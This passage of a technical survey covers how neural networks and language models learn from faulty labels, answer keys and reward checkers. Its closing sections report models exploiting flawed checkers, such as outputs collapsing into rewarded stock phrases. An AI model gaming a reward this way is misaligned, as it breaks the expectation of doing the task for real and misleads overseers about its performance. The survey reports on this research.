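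Their networks had one hidden layer and a separate input for each possible value of each number. Training was full-batch, meaning that every step used the whole training set. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones. This happened with small and large networks and with several optimizers, and the gap was wider at lower noise rates.

To explain this, Liu and Lu compared how much one small step lowers the loss per clean example and per mislabeled example:

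$$s_c = \frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_w)}{n_c}, \qquad s_w = \frac{g_w\cdot(g_c+g_w)}{n_w}$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_w$ are the summed gradients of the $n_c$ clean and $n_w$ mislabeled examples. At the start of training, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but each step still lowered the loss on both groups, and by more per mislabeled example than per clean one. Liu and Lu attribute this difference to the smaller number of mislabeled examples, since their total drop in loss is divided among fewer examples.

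The small number of mislabeled examples cannot be the whole reason their labels are fitted faster. Fewer examples also have a shorter summed gradient, and the conflict between the correct and mislabeled groups slows each mislabeled example more, on average, when there are fewer of them. The wrong labels can be fitted faster only if their gradients cancel one another less than those of the correct labels do.

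The structure of the task may produce this difference. The pair (5, 9), for example, has the sum 14. No other pair that begins with 5 or ends with 9 has that sum, so these related pairs, when correctly labeled, all push the network toward other answers. If (5, 9) is mislabeled as 20, however, the related pairs (5, 15) and (11, 9) have the correct label 20, so they push the network toward the wrong label. On average, a mislabeled pair has about one related training pair with the same label, while a correctly labeled pair has only about 0.3 at a noise rate of 30% and 0.8 at 80%. This calculation is consistent with the wider gap at low noise rates, though Liu and Lu did not test this explanation.

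They also looked for the effect on MNIST, using a perceptron with two hidden layers and full-batch training, so each epoch is a single step. The table gives the accuracy on the training labels after the first two epochs. The last column gives the accuracy on the wrong labels expected from accidental matches alone, if the network classifies mislabeled digits as well as clean ones and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other classes.

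| Noise rate | Epoch | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Wrong labels, by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.5% | 46.3% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.8% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.7% | 48.1% | 5.8% |

On MNIST, accidental matches account for nearly all of the accuracy on wrong labels. After one step, the network was worse than chance at recognizing digits, so its wrong answers often matched wrong labels. By the second step, the usual order had returned. The result is therefore not evidence that a network memorizes wrong labels first on pictures. In the arithmetic task, accidental matches could produce less than 1% accuracy on the wrong labels, but the networks went on to fit almost all of those labels, so the effect there is real.

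Liu and Lu expect, but did not test, that small batches weaken or remove the effect, because a step that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch does little for the different errors in the next, while full-batch training pushes the weights in the same direction at every step. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-34, trained on small batches, did fit clean examples first. But the theorems for linear classifiers and for clustered data predict that clean patterns come first under full-batch gradient descent too. The difficulty of the rule therefore seems to matter more than the batch size.

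Early stopping would not help with such a rule. The networks soon reached 100% accuracy on their training labels, but their accuracy on new pairs improved substantially only much later, a delay known as grokking. A network stopped before it memorized the wrong labels would not yet be able to add new pairs correctly.

### The rule inside a network that memorized the noise

At a noise rate of 80%, the correct label for a given pair is still 28 times as common as any particular wrong one, so by the counting rule a network can learn the addition rule. Liu and Lu found that their networks did learn it but often predicted incorrectly because they had also memorized the wrong labels.

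They looked for the rule in the form of waves. Each hidden unit has three lists of 113 weights, one for each value of the first number $a$, one for the second number $b$ and one for the result $c$. For networks whose units square their input, earlier work had found an exact solution in which each list is a cosine wave of the same frequency $\omega$:

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113}+\varphi_a\Big), \quad \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113}+\varphi_b\Big), \quad \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{113}+\varphi_c\Big), \qquad \varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c$$

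The unit squares the sum of the first two waves, which produces their product. This product contains a cosine of the sum of the two waves' angles, which is a wave in $a+b$. Multiplying by the third wave gives a term that depends only on $a+b-c$ and is largest when $c$ is the correct result. The other terms cancel when many units with different phases $\varphi$ add their outputs.

Liu and Lu's main networks used ReLU units, for which nobody has an exact solution, but the trained weights contained similar waves. For each unit, they found the strongest frequency in the list for $c$ and removed every other frequency from all three lists, a step they call frequency filtering. A network trained with 80% label noise had near-perfect test accuracy after filtering. The removed parts fitted many of the wrong labels but contributed little to accuracy on new pairs.

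A similar filter worked less completely on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

The filter requires knowing in advance what the solution looks like. When Liu and Lu instead selected whole units with a general measure of importance, which requires no knowledge of the task, test accuracy improved much less. The experiment shows that a network can fit wrong labels first and still learn the correct rule, but it does not provide a method for cleaning up an image classifier, because there is no comparable formula for photographs.

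### Correct examples that stand alone

If a picture resembles nothing else in the training set, a network has to memorize its label even when the label is correct. Feldman argues that a classifier needs to memorize such labels to be as accurate as possible.

He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of a certain species photographed from a certain angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. A training set of $n$ examples therefore contains many subpopulations with only one example each. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, memorizing its one label improves predictions on about $1/n$ of new inputs. If it is far rarer, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart, so a method that avoids memorizing the useless labels also misses the useful ones.

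Feldman's theorem states what this costs. Each lone example that a method fails to fit raises its error, compared with the best possible method, by at least

$$\tau = \frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation appears exactly once with a probability proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau$ is the average frequency of those that do. In one example, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples stand alone. A method that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the lowest possible one, which is about 15% with ten classes.

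Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorizing but don't remove it. If a share $1-\kappa$ of the labels is replaced at random, the minimum accuracy lost by not fitting a lone example is multiplied by $\kappa$. With 40% of the labels replaced, the 7 points would become about 4. But for a mislabeled picture of a common kind, the other examples already indicate the true class, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm.

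In principle, then, a method could memorize lone examples and ignore wrong labels in well-represented groups. A partly trained network should be confident that a mislabeled picture of a common kind belongs to another class, but unsure about a picture unlike any other. A loss threshold does not capture this difference. The theory assumes that the network can group examples suitably, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far these results extend to more typical datasets.

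### Costs for small subgroups

The same theory predicts that limiting memorization hurts small groups more than large ones. Feldman calculated the harm for a method that lets one example raise the probability of its own label by at most 0.5. The examples are correctly labeled, fall into ten classes and have the same kind of long-tailed frequencies.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from limited memorization |
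|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose one group in a dataset has 50,000 examples and another has 10,000, and each is made up of 5,000 different subpopulations. Under the same limit, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy. If two groups are the same size, the one with more varied examples loses more.

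Experiments on real pictures support the first part of the argument, that memorizing individual labels can improve accuracy on new data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training set. For every training example, they compared how often networks trained with it predicted its label with how often networks trained without it did. The difference, an estimate of Feldman's measure of memorization, was above 0.25 for 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures.

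On ImageNet, about 32% of the examples had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Although these included outliers and mislabeled pictures, removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random examples.

Feldman and Zhang also searched for training pictures that strongly affected the accuracy on individual test pictures of the same class. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test pictures. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of those 888 depended strongly on only one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of this loss came from the 888 test pictures, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

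Part of this effect arises because the CIFAR-100 test set contains many near-copies of training pictures, and memorizing a training picture helps a network classify its near-copy. The pairs of training and test pictures with the strongest links were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of these showed similar pictures from different sources. The networks were trained to the end, so the study does not show when they fitted the memorized examples.

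*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* directly tested whether blocking memorization lowers accuracy, using the regularizer that reduces how well an extra output layer can learn random labels. On the full ImageNet, the regularizer raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared on smaller subsets of ImageNet, and test accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer pictures per class. Replacing the near-copies in CIFAR-100's test set reduced this drop, so the near-copies explain part of it.

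The harm to subgroups was clearest on a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes. A Vision Transformer trained with the regularizer no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images, and accuracy on larger classes improved only sometimes. The same setting that keeps a network from memorizing wrong labels can therefore also keep it from learning rare classes at all.

However, the correlation between Feldman and Zhang's memorization values and the random-label measure was only 0.08 across the CIFAR-100 training pictures. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* attributes this to cases that Feldman's measure misses. If two rare pictures closely resemble each other, a network can predict the label of one after training on the other, so neither gets a high value even if the network has memorized both. The losses on rare classes therefore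 fit Feldman's prediction, but they do not show that the regularizer blocked the specific kind of memorization in his theorem.

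## Language models trained on faulty labels

Most networks in the experiments so far started from random weights, so all they learned came from the training set with the wrong labels. But developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pretraining) and then train it on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want (fine-tuning). By the time a faulty example appears in fine-tuning, the model can already answer many questions of the same kind.

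### Familiar facts before unfamiliar ones

The clearest evidence that language models learn some examples before others during fine-tuning comes from facts that are true but new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google language model, to answer short factual questions from memory, such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

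Before fine-tuning, they put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classified a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions, and as known otherwise.

They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on held-out questions peaked when the model had fitted most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. The peak came after 5 to 10 epochs in most of the sets. By epoch 50 the model reproduced every training answer, and its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

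To see whether the unknown facts caused the fall, Gekhman and colleagues removed them and trained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the unknown facts did no harm as long as the model had not fitted them. After 50 epochs, the sets with unknown facts did worse than the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. A linear formula described the results well:

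$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set that are known and unknown facts the model has fitted. If half the training set is unknown facts, fitting them all should therefore cause a drop of about 4.2 points, which is what they measured.

The training made the model worse at recalling facts that it could state before. Among test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, a version trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% right at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns a general habit of hallucinating, or giving answers with no basis in its pretraining. When they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered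 stayed at 61.8% throughout training, though it answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions.

This study used one model and only correct training answers. The researchers considered using invented facts but worried that these might behave differently from real ones. The model learned familiar facts first, but the study did not test how a model fits false statements. A later study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), found that adding a few known facts late in training reduces the hallucinations.

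### Why familiarity replaces simplicity

"Benedict is in Hubbard County" is no more complicated than "Paris is in France", but the model fits it later because the other training examples do not help the model learn it. For a known fact, the model already links the question to the answer, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach it to answer briefly and directly. The examples of known facts all pull the weights toward answering that way. An unknown fact needs a new link of its own, much as a wrong label in the example with 100 pictures needed a weight for one picture's odd shadow.

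The description-length view of simplicity also implies that what counts as simple depends on what pretraining has already stored in the weights. Recording an answer takes one bit if the model already gives it a probability of one half, but about ten bits if the probability is one in a thousand.

Pretraining changes which label errors a network is slow to fit. A network starting from random weights is slow to fit errors that have no shared pattern, whereas a pretrained model should be slow to fit errors that contradict what it already predicts. It should fit a popular misconception early if it absorbed that misconception in pretraining, and an obscure truth late.

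### Labels from a weaker model

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI led by Collin Burns studied labels whose errors come from another model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) presents the set-up as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. Use the teacher to label new examples.
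3. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Compare the student with the teacher and with an identical large model fine-tuned on correct labels.

The students consistently did better than their teachers but usually fell well short of models trained on correct labels. In the best-known result, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a teacher at the level of GPT-2. An added loss term rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagreed. With this term, the student came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Like ELR, the term helps the model keep its own predictions when they conflict with the given labels.

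When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so memorizing individual labels could hardly explain the drop. The student was instead learning to predict the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment improved the results, but identifying that moment required the true labels, which the set-up assumes are unavailable.

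A student model is more likely to learn a teacher model's errors than random ones, because the teacher's labels depend on the input. When the teacher mislabels a question, it usually gives nearly identical questions the same wrong label. In any group where the teacher is mostly wrong, the wrong label is therefore the most common one, and by the counting rule the student should learn it. More data helps against random errors but only reinforces the teacher's mistakes. Given unlimited examples, enough capacity and long enough training, a student reproduces the teacher exactly.

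A student can therefore outperform its teacher only if the teacher's mistakes are harder for it to fit than the truth. Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025 that this can happen even without pretraining. Their teacher and student are both random-feature networks, which have two layers: the first stays fixed at random values, and only the second is trained. The teacher learns from unlimited correct data but has few hidden units, so its errors come from its small size. The student has many more units and trains only on the teacher's labels, yet it can outperform the teacher if training stops early.

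An invented example with a fast and a slow direction, like the one used for double descent, shows how a student can be more accurate than its teacher. Suppose the true pattern has strength 1 along the fast direction ($\lambda = 1$) and 0 along the slow one ($\lambda = 0.01$). The teacher has learned the pattern at strength 0.95 and adds an error of 0.4 along the slow direction, for a squared error of 0.16. A student trained on its labels for a time of 5 has learned nearly all of the fast part and 5% of the slow error, so its squared error is 0.004. By time 500 it has copied nearly all of the slow error, and its squared error has risen to the teacher's 0.16. No stopping time brings the fast part above 0.95, because nothing in the labels indicates that the teacher is wrong there.

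*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, for regression tasks and under certain assumptions, that a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. The squared-error version is easiest to follow. Let $f$ be the truth, $w$ the teacher and $s$ the student. If the functions available to the student form a convex set that contains $f$, and training finds the one closest to $w$, then

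$$\|s-f\|^2 \le \|w-f\|^2 - \|w-s\|^2$$

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student differs from the teacher by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the difference is zero and the guaranteed gain disappears. For classification, the paper concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), and that the student should not train for too long.

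### Learning from rewards

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning without showing it correct answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests. A solution that matches the key or passes the tests earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

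The most common method, GRPO, scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions match the answer key, those two score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. If none match, all eight score zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. A wrong answer key therefore matters only if the model sometimes produces the wrong answer it lists, whereas a wrong label in classification always affects the weights.

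In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 800 math problems and replaced a share of the answer keys with wrong ones. In one version, the wrong keys were strings the model was unlikely ever to write. In the other, they were wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows the average accuracy on six sets of math problems, which was 24.8% before training.

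| Share of wrong keys | Keys the model is unlikely to produce | Keys from the model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Wrong answer keys mostly waste training time if the model never produces those answers. The model still improved a good deal when 90% of the keys were of this kind, but it ended up worse than before training when 90% came from its own mistakes.

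Yang and colleagues also tracked problems with correct and wrong keys separately, which makes their study the closest counterpart to the experiments that measured retained fractions. They scored the model's most common answer to each problem against the true answer. With half of the keys wrong, accuracy at first rose about equally in both groups, so an early-learning phase does occur here. Later, accuracy kept rising on the problems with correct keys and lagged on those with wrong keys.

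The explanation is also similar. Learning to solve a correctly keyed problem helps with other problems, including those whose keys are wrong. Yang and colleagues proved that correct answers gain ground if the share of wrong keys is below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

where $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average strengths of the pulls from correct and wrong keys, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning one problem helps with another. If the two pulls are equally strong and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The proof also assumes that the model initially gives the right answer more often than the wrong one on the key.

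One remedy for wrong answer keys replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and has also been the most common over past epochs. With 50% of keys wrong, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong keys were answers the model never produces, and from 35.5% to 41.9% when they were the model's own mistakes. The small-loss rule cut accuracy to 18.1% when the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, because a small loss in this kind of training often means that the solutions were all correct or all incorrect and there was little to learn.

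### When the wrong answers are the familiar ones

In 2025, several studies reported that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct rewards. Most strikingly, Qwen2.5-Math improved on standard math tests even when trained with random rewards or supposedly all-wrong answer keys. Later work offers less surprising explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains to test problems that the model had memorized in pretraining and that the training then led it to recall. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards can reinforce useful behavior that the prompt already elicits, and that the effect depends on the starting model.

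Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong keys, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked incorrect. At least 16% of them were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. They removed the correct ones and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, than when trained on correct keys, and about the same as when rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, with no safe level.

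There was no sign of a clean phase in this experiment. The model earned 149% more reward on average with the wrong keys than with the correct ones. The wrong answers were its own, so it could reproduce them from the start, whereas it had to learn many of the right ones. The assumption in Yang and colleagues' proof excludes this case. However, one run used only wrong keys and the other only correct ones, so the comparison does not show which the model would fit first in a mixed set.

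Using random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as answer keys did even more harm and left the model below its starting accuracy. This seems to conflict with the finding that keys the model never produces do little damage. The harm probably arises because a model can match a key in this range by luck, and training then rewards the matching guess.

Human errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five large models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

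Whether a clean phase occurs also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on problem sets in which 0% to 90% of the answer keys were wrong. On math, Llama's training reward rose along nearly the same curve at every noise rate. If Llama had fitted the correct keys first, the reward would have paused near the share of correct keys, as training accuracy did in the MNIST runs. Llama's accuracy on new problems fell once half or more of the keys were wrong. Qwen, which had seen much more mathematics in pretraining, handled wrong keys well in math and science but not on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

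Rahman and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a small Llama model further pretraining on mathematics and then fine-tuning it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. The model could then learn from noisy rewards, which it had failed to do before. The fine-tuning was essential, and the additional pretraining strengthened its effect. This is the best evidence that whether a language model learns the right answers before the wrong ones depends on its familiarity with the subject and not just on the noise rate.

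### Checkers that make mistakes

The key can be right and the checker wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes a checker's errors in one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

FPR is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and FNR is the share of right answers that it rejects. If $J$ is positive, errors mainly slow learning. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A reward has only two values, so this is the counting rule for two classes. A checker that flips rewards at random reaches the limit when it flips half of them.

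In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems with randomly flipped rewards. They inverted the rewards of a whole group of solutions with probability $p$, which reverses that group's update to the weights. On average, $1-2p$ of the correct update remains. The model stayed within about 1 point of training without errors up to $p = 20\%$ and within about 2 points at 30%, but lost much more at 40% and above. Flipping the rewards of single solutions did more damage, because it changes which solutions in a group look best. At $p = 10\%$, the best score was 0.864 with single-solution flips and 0.891 with whole-group flips.

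These experiments provide little evidence about late memorization, because Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, which left no fixed error to memorize. Other models also tolerate fewer errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors, but that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

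When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small language model as judge, the result resembled that of a strong student with a weak teacher. The score on real tests rose from 0.487 to 0.704 by step 39, then fell to 0.652 by the end, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the score peaked at 0.871 and hardly fell. Each judge had only one run, but an early peak followed by a decline would be expected if the model first learns to program and then learns what the judge wrongly accepts.

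Gupta and Joshi describe cases in which models fully exploited such errors. In one controlled study, training with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another case, a judge wrongly rewarded stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A fixed flaw like this resembles the marker in a backdoor attack, since every answer containing the phrase earns the same wrong reward, but the model has to write the phrase before training can reinforce it. In the controlled study, the drop in accuracy depended on how often the model wrote the phrase at the start and how much more reward the phrase earned than other answers. The model did not learn to exploit the flaw when the checker rewarded the phrase only half the time.
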